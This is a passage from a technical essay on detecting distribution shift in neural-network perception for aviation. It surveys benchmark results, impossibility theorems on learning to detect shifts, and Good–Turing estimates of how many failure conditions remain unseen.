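A larger comparison gave the same result. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods and found no single winner. They divided the shifted images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" sets, which are easier. Here are four detectors' average AUROCs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet:

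| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (alters internal activations) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The two halves of the table also use networks of different sizes, so the shift is not the only thing that changed.

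On ImageNet alone, a detector's far score gives some indication of its near score. Zhang and colleagues report that scores on near images improve in proportion to scores on far images, but more slowly. For the 19 detectors in their results that need no special training, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.42. But four do badly on both, and without them the correlation is about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 15 detectors. A team could use the far score to discard a poor detector but not to choose among the reasonable ones.

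A team would also have difficulty knowing in advance whether a new shift is near or far. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how well detectors had done on them, which is sensible for a benchmark but requires images of the shift.

Detectors can fail even on shifts that look easy. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of three detectors on each of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. On VGG16, the detectors had AUROCs of 85% to 89% for photographs of house numbers, but 5.5%, 6.0% and 33% for images of pure random noise. On DenseNet, the same detectors reached 95% to 99% on the same noise. A developer who tested the VGG16 detectors only on photographs would have had no reason to expect random noise to pass as normal.

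### Training on example outliers

If detectors miss unfamiliar shifts, a developer could train them on unfamiliar examples. In outlier exposure, the best-known method, the network also trains on images outside its classes and learns to give low confidence to all of them. Developers hope it will then give low confidence to other unfamiliar images too.

A fair test needs outliers of a different kind from those in training. Zhang and colleagues made sure that the two sets had no classes in common, which their benchmark's first version had not done. With shared classes, they point out, the task silently becomes ordinary classification. Their results for MSP, without and with outlier exposure, are:

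| Ordinary images | Near, without → with | Far, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 → 94.8 | 90.7 → 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 → 88.3 | 77.8 → 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes) | 83.3 → 84.8 | 90.1 → 89.0 |

In the first two rows, the benefit of training on outliers carries over to new classes. In the third, there is almost no benefit on near images and a small loss on far ones. Two other methods that train on outliers also did worse than plain MSP on ImageNet-200's far images.

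One possible reason is where the images came from. In the CIFAR tests, the training outliers and some of the near test images came from ImageNet, but the ordinary images did not. A network could therefore learn to recognise ImageNet pictures regardless of their content. It could not use this shortcut in the ImageNet-200 test, where the ordinary images and the training outliers came from the same collection. Nobody tested this explanation in the comparison, and the datasets also differ in other ways, including size. A runway team should still take the possibility seriously, because a detector whose example outliers all came from one simulator might learn the simulator's style and miss real glare.

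### Which threats testers have used

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes building test data for perception monitors as a form of fault injection. It also describes how researchers produce each threat and which monitors they have tried on it:

| Threat | How testers produce it | Monitors tried on it include |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of no known class | Combine two datasets, or withhold some classes from training | Confidence scores, distances between internal descriptions, autoencoders, ensembles |
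| Degraded pictures, weather and light | Artificial corruption, driving simulators | Confidence scores, autoencoders, comparison with lidar |
| Familiar objects with an unfamiliar look | No dedicated test set described | – |
| Deliberate attacks | Attack algorithms | Checks of whether the answer survives small changes to the image or network |

The third row covers pedestrians in winter clothes and overturned trucks. Analysts have listed this threat, but the distribution-shift tests in the survey mostly alter the pixels, the weather or the light, and these artificial changes are much easier to produce in quantity than scenes with overturned trucks.

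The survey warns against concluding which technique works best, because researchers use different test methods and get conflicting results. It cites an earlier comparison in which several monitors performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag fog. In most tests of distribution shift, flagging a foggy picture counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues propose treating a blurred or foggy picture of a known object as ordinary, because the network should recognise the object anyway, so flagging it is a false alarm. They call this full-spectrum detection. When they added images from ImageNet-C to the ordinary set, they found the task a significant challenge for all current approaches. A detector with a good record on unknown objects may therefore raise many needless alarms in bad weather.

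An alarm also doesn't usually show which shift caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that standard detectors typically give similar scores to different types of shift. A team could not use the scores alone to sort its alarms in service into listed and unlisted conditions, and someone would have to look at the pictures.

Aviation tests are scarcer but closer to the actual task. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulated taxiing experiment by Cofer and colleagues, who combined four monitors that used other sensors, conventional vision software and an autoencoder. On the experimental data, the monitors prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. This measure is better than an AUROC because it counts dangerous outcomes, but it is still a catch rate for the situations in that dataset, so it is a value of c_listed.

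The case for catching unlisted shifts is stronger for monitors that use a second kind of sensor. One in the survey compares a camera network's division of a scene into regions with the shapes that a lidar measures. Like a comparison between two vanes, this check does not depend on how much the picture resembles the training data, so it might catch an error from a cause nobody had listed. It works only for tasks with a geometrical component, such as locating a runway, and not for reading a sign. Researchers tested it with artificial corruption too, so the case that it would catch errors from unlisted causes rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

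### What a good average supports

A benchmark average gives every collection of shifted images the same weight, but a detector in service meets some shifts far more often than others. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives scores for each collection, which show how much an average can hide:

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
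|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.7 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 39.2 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 58.6 |

MSP is better by 9 points on average, but Mahalanobis is better by 17 on Textures, which consists of surface patterns. The AUROC for a mixture of shifts is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how often each shift occurs. If a system received only images like those in SSB-hard and Textures, Mahalanobis would be the better choice once more than about 51% of them were like those in Textures. We can't get the actual percentage from the benchmark, for the same reason that we can't get a failure rate for glare from a handbook.

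A good average is evidence that the detector works on the shifts in the benchmark and probably on similar ones, since Mintun and colleagues found that robustness carries over between similar corruptions. It is also a reason to prefer the detector to one with a very poor average, but it does not justify using the same figure for c_unlisted.

A team can get direct evidence about c_unlisted by holding out whole types of shift. Mintun and colleagues recommend this for corruptions, with test types that are dissimilar to the development types. For the runway camera, the team might tune its detector on fog, snow and darkness, fix the threshold, and then test it on glare and raindrops. The catch rate on glare and raindrops is measured on shifts that played no part in the design.

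The sample is small, though, because its size is the number of shift types, not the number of images. If a detector passed on nine of ten held-out types, a standard 95% interval for the share of all types it would pass on would run from about 55% to 99.7%. Even this assumes that the ten are a random sample of all types, but they are types that somebody thought of, and the unlisted ones may be more unusual.

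### Does broad pretraining close the gap?

One objection is that these experiments mostly used networks trained on narrow collections of images. A vast and varied training set includes most kinds of weather, light and clutter, so fewer shifts should be new to a network trained on it. That network may also learn better internal representations, which a detector could use.

Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and found that they did not do consistently worse on the ten new corruptions than on the original types. The network first trained on a huge set of loosely labelled pictures made the fewest errors of the five on both sets, 38.1% on the original types and 39.2% on the new ones. DeepAugment with AugMix came close on the original types, with 41.0%, but fell well behind on the new ones, with 48.3%.

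This supports part of the reply. The pretrained network was more accurate on both sets, though some of the difference may be due to its size, since it was much larger than some of the others. But two networks trained only on ImageNet, EfficientNet and ResNeSt, did slightly better on the new corruptions than on the old, so broad pretraining was not necessary to avoid the loss. The simpler explanation is that methods lose accuracy on new corruptions when their training resembles the old ones.

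The usual examples of broad pretraining for detectors are CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A detector based on CLIP can compare a picture with the names of the permitted classes and flag it if none fits well. Unlike a detector built on a narrow network, it can use what the model has learned about objects outside those classes. But comparing pictures with class names is poorly suited to the runway camera's problem, because a runway in glare still matches the word "runway" even when the network has put the runway's far end in the wrong place.

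Pretraining also makes it harder to test whether catching the listed shifts predicts catching others. Zhang and colleagues require a classifier to train only on ordinary images, so that the shifted ones are new to it, but they had to make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2. If a detector based on CLIP does well on foggy runways, CLIP's pretraining data may have included thousands of them. The result is still evidence that the detector can handle fog, but not that it can handle a condition missing from the pretraining data. A team that cannot search those data has no reliable way to choose such a condition for the test.

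## Can any detector be guaranteed against shifts nobody has listed?

A team can set a detector's false alarm rate using only ordinary images, by moving the threshold until, say, 5% of them raise an alarm. But the detection rate depends on which shifts occur, and ordinary images don't contain that information. A guarantee against unlisted shifts would be a minimum for c_unlisted that holds whatever shift occurs. Statisticians and machine learning theorists have proved in several ways that ordinary data can't provide such a minimum without further assumptions. The same limit applies to a sensor that reports a single number.

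### Three checks on one number

Suppose a sensor's healthy readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A designer sets up three checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. The range check flags any reading outside ±1.96. The variance check flags a run of 20 readings if their sample variance is below 0.47 or above 1.73. The mean check flags a run of 20 if their average is outside ±0.44. The table shows how often each check raises an alarm.

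| What the sensor reports | Range check | Variance check | Mean check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy readings | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stuck at 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stuck at 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Healthy readings plus a bias of 1 | 17% | 5% | 99% |
| Twice the normal spread | 33% | 98% | 33% |
| +1 and −1 in turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The range check never catches a value stuck at 0.5, because 0.5 is an ordinary reading. The variance check always catches this stuck value. But a constant bias doesn't change the variance, so the variance check flags a biased sensor no more often than a healthy one. The mean check is good at catching a bias of 1, but it catches a bias of 0.1 only 7% of the time.

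All three checks miss a sensor that alternates between +1 and −1. A designer who knew of this fault could easily add a check for it, but some other pattern would pass all four. If the sensor replayed an old recording of healthy readings, its output would have the same distribution as healthy data, so no check on that output alone could do better than chance, and detecting the fault would require another measurement.

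Classical monitors therefore have the same limit as OOD detectors, but their designers know which faults to look for. Sensors often freeze or pick up a bias and rarely alternate between two exact values, so a monitor that checks for freezing and bias can have high coverage of the failures that actually happen. The false alarm rates in the top row come from the healthy distribution, but somebody had to specify a fault to get the results in every other row.

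### Sensitivity to one shift costs sensitivity to another

A sensor that freezes at a random moment keeps reporting a value drawn from the distribution of its healthy readings. Any check on a single reading, however sophisticated, will therefore flag that value with a probability equal to the check's false alarm rate.

The same arithmetic applies to images. If ordinary images fall into 100 equally common kinds, and each shift leaves only one kind, then any detector with a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary images has an average detection rate of exactly 5% across the 100 shifts. It may catch five of the shifts every time and the rest never, or catch each of them 5% of the time.

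*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) showed that every detector does no better than chance against some shift. A detector reduces each image to a score, and different images can share a score. Suppose approaches over water and over forest produce the same distribution of scores. If the aircraft moves from a mixture of the two to water alone, the images come from a new distribution but the distribution of scores stays the same, so the detector's AUROC is 50%, which is chance.

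Collecting many readings before deciding helps, as the variance and mean checks show, but only up to a point. Goodness-of-fit tests check whether a sample came from a stated distribution. A sample can depart from that distribution in many ways, such as a change in the mean, and the statistician Arnold Janssen showed in 2000 that any such test has real power against only a few of them. Against small departures of most other kinds, the test raises an alarm hardly more often than it does on healthy data.

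A calculation shows how the number of directions matters. (It is an illustration and not Janssen's proof.) Suppose a monitor tracks many independent quantities, each standard normal on ordinary images, and a shift moves one of them by 3. A designer who knows which one will move can check it alone and catch the shift 85% of the time. A designer who doesn't know can add up the squares of all the quantities, or give each quantity its own stricter threshold. With the overall false alarm rate held at 5%, the alarm rates are:

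| Quantities tracked | Sum of squares | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 16% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 10% |

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar effect in real detectors. They ran the Mahalanobis detector on four networks trained on ImageNet, first with all the network's internal features and then with only those that best separated ImageNet from one shifted collection of images. Selecting features this way raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one collection made the detector worse on others. A designer therefore needs examples of a shift to find the features that reveal it.

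### What a conformal p-value guarantees

The false alarm side has a much happier theory. A conformal p-value compares a new image's score with the scores of ordinary images that the team has set aside for calibration. If k of n calibration images score at least as high as the new one, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p is 5% or less. With 99 calibration images, this means an alarm when the new image ranks among the top five of the 100. If the new image is ordinary too, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. (Ties can only lower it.) The proof does not depend on the network, the score or the shape of the data. It only requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

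The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 images, the long-run false alarm rate for the set it actually drew will usually be between 1.7% and 10%. With 9,999, the range narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%. Exchangeability can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, 10,000 video frames from 20 approaches provide far less information than 10,000 independent images, and a calibration set from summer may give the wrong rate in winter.

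None of this guarantees detection. If the team replaced the detector's score with a random number, the p-values would still be valid, and the detector would flag 5% of all images, including 5% of those that lead to a wrong runway position.

Also, p is not the probability that an image is ordinary. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is shifted and the detector catches 90% of those, with a 5% false alarm rate. Only about 1.8% of its alarms would be for shifted images. This calculation relies on assumed values for the detection rate and the frequency of shifts, which calibration does not provide.

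### More ordinary data does not close the gap

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines what it would mean for a detector to learn to recognise shifts from ordinary examples alone. The definition covers a set of possible situations, each of which pairs a distribution of ordinary inputs with a distribution of shifted ones. Detection is learnable if, as ordinary examples accumulate, an algorithm's error rate approaches the lowest achievable one in every situation in the set, however common shifted inputs are.

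If the set includes every situation, detection is not learnable, because some inputs can be either ordinary or shifted. Suppose pictures of thin haze make up 10% of ordinary images and 40% of shifted ones. Let α be the share of all images that are shifted. Flagging haze adds 0.1 × (1 − α) to the error rate, and accepting it adds 0.4 × α. Flagging is better only if α is above 20%, but α cannot be estimated from ordinary images alone. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on α. In that case, the reason is that the best ranking of images for one shift may not be the best for another.

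Fang and colleagues show that detection isn't learnable if the algorithm chooses from a family of rules with a finite VC dimension, even when no input can be both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way, and a finite one is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning. The theorem also assumes that, for any given input, the family contains a rule that flags it, and that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs.

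Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the rules and let the algorithm take as many examples as it liked before stopping. They proved that no algorithm can keep its expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every situation. The idea of the proof fits on a number line:

1. Ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, possibly with a tiny gap somewhere. If there is a gap, all shifted inputs fall at one point inside it.
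2. If the gap is narrow enough, a sample will almost certainly contain nothing from that stretch whether the gap exists or not. The algorithm therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.
3. Let q be the probability that the algorithm accepts a given point. If the shifted inputs fall there, its error rate is at least αq.
4. If there is no gap, the algorithm rejects a share 1 − q of ordinary inputs, and its error rate is at least (1 − α)(1 − q).
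5. Raising q makes one of these worse and lowering it makes the other worse. The best compromise is q = 1 − α, where both equal α(1 − α).

If 10% of images are shifted, the floor on the error rate is 9%. A system with no detector would have an error rate of 10%, because it would miss every shifted image and raise no false alarms.

The gap can arise in practice. A lighting condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 approaches. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about whether the condition is rare in normal service or never occurs there.

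Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for algorithms that work with a fixed number of examples. It assumes that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that can be divided into ordinary and shifted in every possible way, and that probability can be spread over them freely. For example, there might be 3,000 kinds of scene, of which 2,000 are ordinary and 1,000 appear only after a shift. A team with 1,000 photographs of ordinary scenes is missing at least 1,000 ordinary kinds, and nothing distinguishes those from the shifted kinds. If a fraction α of images are shifted, a detector that flags every unfamiliar scene raises false alarms on at least half of the ordinary images, so its error rate is at least (1 − α)/2. A detector that accepts unfamiliar scenes misses all the shifted ones, so its error rate is α. No detector can guarantee an error rate below the smaller of these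 two.

For any α up to one third, the smaller figure is α, the error rate of a system with no detector. These error rates treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but an aircraft designer would not. A designer who feared misses more might flag everything unfamiliar, and would then have to accept false alarms on half of all ordinary images.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Both papers also prove positive results, each by excluding some of the troublesome situations. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between cases where a sample size fixed in advance is enough and cases where the size needed depends on the unknown distribution. All the rows below assume that no input can be both ordinary and shifted.

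| Further assumption | Learnable at some sample size? | Learnable at a size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Shifted inputs are more than a known distance τ from ordinary ones | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The density of ordinary or shifted inputs changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ordinary inputs fill a region with no hollows | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
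| The same, and their distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The minimum-distance assumption allows a very simple detector, which accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never misses a shifted input, and its false alarm rate falls as training examples fill the ordinary region. But filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose the region is 1 unit across, τ is 0.1, and the team wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. The proof shows that about 2,400 examples are enough in one dimension, 155,000 in two and 9 × 10²⁰ in ten. Fewer are sometimes enough, and real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. However, even a small greyscale picture has 307,200 dimensions, one for each pixel.

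Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is also a poor measure of danger. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, a dog that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by 100 grey levels moves the image a distance of √400 × 100 = 2,000. Brightening the whole picture by a barely visible 5 levels moves it √307,200 × 5, or about 2,770. A detector that used this distance and tolerated the brightening would therefore also accept the dog.

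The "no hollows" assumption means that any blend of two ordinary inputs is also ordinary. This is plausible for a few physical measurements, such as airspeed and altitude within a simple flight envelope, but not for photographs, because blending two of them produces a double exposure, which is not an ordinary photograph.

Fang and colleagues prove that for some fully connected network architectures, when ordinary and shifted inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that learnability in the limit of unlimited examples does not help a team with a million examples. More usefully, they show that detection can be learnable when only a finite number of ordinary distributions are possible, provided a single rule can come close to the best achievable result on the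 ordinary data and on every permitted shift at once. They conclude, in line with the benchmark comparisons, that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Unusual features, uncertain labels and new distributions

Working detectors also depend on assumptions, which their developers do not always state. A distance detector relies on shifted images having unusual internal features, and a confidence detector such as MSP relies on the network being unsure how to classify them. Li and colleagues argue that neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution, and that minor improvements to the detectors cannot remove the mismatch.

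A network learns only the features that help with its task. When Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54% on the dogs, barely better than guessing. Measuring distance between features instead of pixels therefore does not guarantee the separation that the positive theorems require.

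To estimate how much information the features contain, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and shifted images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet and a closely related collection. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

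Detectors that rely on a network's confidence can reject ordinary images and accept shifted ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably have low confidence in any one label, and detectors barely separated these photographs from shifted ones (an AUROC of about 60%). Confidence was also as high for pictures of striped surfaces as for ordinary images. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of shifted ones.

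Some researchers focus on the part of a network's uncertainty that comes from limited data, hoping it will be high for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that this part shrinks as ordinary training data accumulates and would vanish with unlimited ordinary data, even though shifted images would still exist. In their small demonstration, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Another option is to model the distribution of ordinary images directly and flag the improbable ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary readings have a mean of 0, shifted readings have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the ordinary readings assigns low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model with its mean wrongly set far below 0 assigns lower probability to higher readings and reaches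 92%, the best possible. If the shifted readings had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model would score 8%. Modeling ordinary data more accurately can therefore make detection worse, and the best model depends on the shift.

The reason is visible in Bayes' rule. The probability that x is shifted depends on the ratio

p(x | shifted) / p(x | ordinary).

Ordinary data can help to estimate the denominator, but the numerator is a description of the shifts.

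A developer could supply that description by training the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Li and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect representative examples in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected input is different each time.

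Their critique convincingly explains why existing detectors have no general guarantee. They propose methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but these have the same problem because the estimate requires the same missing numerator. The runway camera also needs an alarm when the position is wrong, whether or not anything has shifted, and these methods don't quite provide that. In tests by Li and colleagues, training on example outliers reduced a network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%, so improving the detector can increase the number of errors it has to catch.

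### Shifts that never happen or do no harm

The impossibility proofs rely on a worst-case shift for each detector, which weather need not produce. A team might reasonably doubt that its aircraft will ever meet a shift confined to one tiny gap in the training data. Even if it did, the network might well find the runway, because it was trained on images from both sides of the gap. Similarly, a change from mixed terrain to water alone is harmless if the network works well over water.

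Garov and Chaudhuri raise much of this objection themselves. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and that average-case analysis could be more encouraging than worst-case analysis. They also note that shifted inputs differ in how hard they are to classify. The theorems are therefore no evidence that a particular detector will perform badly in service. Deliberate attacks are an exception, because an attacker can look for the shift that a detector misses.

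But a guarantee has to exclude the awkward shifts, and ordinary data does not justify excluding them. To average over cases, the team must know how often each kind of shift occurs. To ignore harmless shifts, it must know which ones are harmless, and that requires shifted images in which it knows the runway's true position. The designer of a vane's monitor gets this kind of knowledge from a failure list.

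An assumption like the minimum distance τ has one advantage over a list, because it covers every shift beyond that distance, including those nobody has imagined. However, it is hard to check. The team can measure how far its known shifted images lie from its ordinary ones, and τ can be no larger than the smallest distance it finds, but an unlisted shift might be closer.

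## Can the share of unseen conditions be estimated?

A detector's frequent misses on unlisted conditions would do little harm if those conditions rarely caused failures. The formula for total coverage multiplies c_unlisted by 1 − p, so a team that could show p to be 0.9999 would hardly need a guarantee about the detector. Working through parts or guide words gives no value for p, but experience might. A team that keeps meeting new kinds of failure has reason to expect more of them than a team that has met only familiar kinds for years. Statisticians have developed an estimate based on this intuition.

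### The chance that the next scene is new

Alan Turing devised the estimate during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order, but a book with a creased binding tends to open at the same page. Turing wanted to know how likely an operator was to pick a sequence that had come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the method in 1953. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire later worked out how large its error can be.

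The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not turned up so far. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that turned up exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a team has sorted 100,000 runway scenes into kinds, and 40 of the kinds appeared exactly once. The estimated share of future scenes that will be of a new kind is 40 / 100,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 2,500.

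This works because a scene picked at random from the collection is new to the other 99,999 only if its kind turned up exactly once, which is true of 40 scenes in 100,000. Adding one scene to 99,999 hardly changes the chance that the next will be new. McAllester and Schapire prove that the estimate is too high or too low on average by at most 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The team doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

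A single estimate can still miss by more than the average error. McAllester and Schapire give an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

For 95% confidence and 100,000 scenes, the added margin is 0.029, so the team could claim only that the missing mass is below about 3%, which is 74 times the estimate. A later theorem, restated in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), roughly halves the margin. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the typical error in the worst case at about 0.0025 for this many scenes, and no other method could guarantee a typical error below about 0.0016.

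These limits are very loose here because they hold for every possible distribution of scenes. If the missing mass were 3%, the team should have seen about 3,000 kinds exactly once, but it saw 40. If we treat the 40 as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events, a rough calculation shows that the missing mass is below about 5 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Sampling error is therefore a small problem for this team, provided the method's assumptions hold.

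The estimate covers only the total probability of unseen conditions, a limit that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes in existing results on missing mass. A missing mass of 4 × 10⁻⁴ could consist of 40 kinds of condition that each occur once in 100,000 scenes, or 4,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million. Another 100,000 scenes would reveal about 63% of the first group but only 1% of the second.

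A kind that has turned up once or twice isn't on firm ground either, because one or two images hardly test a network. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine learning in sensing devices, extends the missing mass to conditions with too few examples to rely on. Good–Turing can estimate this too. The total probability of the kinds that turned up k times is about

(k + 1) × (number of kinds that turned up k + 1 times) / (n − k).

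If 25 kinds appeared twice and 20 appeared three times (invented figures), the kinds seen once have a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ and those seen twice have 6 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the unseen kinds brings the total to 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly four times the missing mass alone.

### Counting failures instead of scenes

The completeness of a failure-mode list is the share of failures it covers, and a small share of scenes can cause most failures. Suppose 40,000 of 100 million scenes are of unseen kinds, and the network fails on 10% of those but on only one in 100,000 of the rest. The unseen kinds would produce 4,000 failures and the rest about 1,000. A list of every kind seen so far would cover 99.96% of scenes but 20% of failures.

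The team should therefore apply the estimate to failures. Suppose it checks a large random sample of approaches against an independent position measurement and finds 200 wrong runway positions. It sorts them by cause, and 12 causes appear only once. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%, so p is about 0.94. The same rough Poisson calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.90 for p. The team can use these values directly in the formula for total coverage.

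The share is harder to estimate for a better network because there are fewer failures to count. If the network misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, the team needs two million approaches to collect 200 failures. The ADIRU fleet had only three known undetected failures in 128 million hours, far too few to estimate what share of such failures would be of a new kind.

### When to stop collecting

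Developers of self-driving cars face a similar question when they collect traffic scenarios such as lane changes and emergency braking. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat it as the coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect picture cards until they have the whole set.

With 1,000 equally likely kinds, the first observation is always new. Once the collector has k kinds, the next observation is new with probability (1,000 − k)/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/(1,000 − k) observations. Adding up the waits gives

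1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,500 observations.

If 1,000 kinds of condition are equally common, it takes 1,000 more observations on average to see the last kind once all the others have been seen. Seeing every kind takes far longer when some are much rarer than others, because a kind that occurs once in 100,000 observations takes 100,000 observations on average to appear.

In practice, nobody knows the full set of types. Hauer and colleagues start with the types a team has already found and their frequencies, then add one imaginary type with a small probability chosen by the team. They simulate random draws to find how many observations would reveal every type, including the imaginary one, with 95% or 99% probability. If the team has already collected more observations than that without finding a new type, it can stop collecting.

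They tried the rule on four sets of types. The table shows how many observations are needed for 95% probability in two of them. The set of six types comes from US driving data, and the set of 30 is an invented extension with types as rare as one in 10,000.

| Probability of the imaginary type | With 6 known types | With 30 known types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
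| 1 in 100,000 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, the number of observations needed is close to three divided by its probability, regardless of the number of known types. The team's choice of that probability therefore largely determines the number, and Hauer and colleagues admit that it is difficult to choose. One of their invented sets has 50,000 observations, which is enough at 99% for an imaginary type with a probability of one in 10,000, but a probability of one in 100,000 would require more than 500,000.

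They interpret a pass as a 99% probability that no such type remains. Strictly, a pass supports only the weaker claim that a type of that frequency would have appeared by now with 99% probability. That claim also applies to each missing type separately, whereas Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all unseen types.

A team can instead measure its scenarios against its operating domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether scenarios from driving data cover all relevant aspects of that domain. This can expose gaps in the data, but not conditions missing from the domain itself.

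### Why fixing each discovery may not help

A team could accept that its list is incomplete and fix each failure as it appears. Whether this works depends on how the remaining failures are distributed. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One car has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, with all kinds equally common within each car. Each car drives a billion test miles, and then the developers fix every kind they have seen. The rows on single sightings and the Good–Turing estimate are additions to Koopman's example.

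| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between occurrences of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up exactly once | probably none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | near 0 | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | no known kind left | 1.01 million |

In the second car, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful fixes improve the interval between surprises by 1%. Koopman calls this a heavy-tail problem, because most of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare events. Both tests produce the same total number of surprises, but they differ in how many kinds of surprise were seen only once. To use this difference, a developer has to keep recording repeats, because a kind that engineers fix as soon as it appears won't turn up a second time.

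Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the second car is an extreme case, but older software offers some evidence that heavy tails are real. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analyse failures from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fix tends to remove a smaller part of the risk. In data they cite from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

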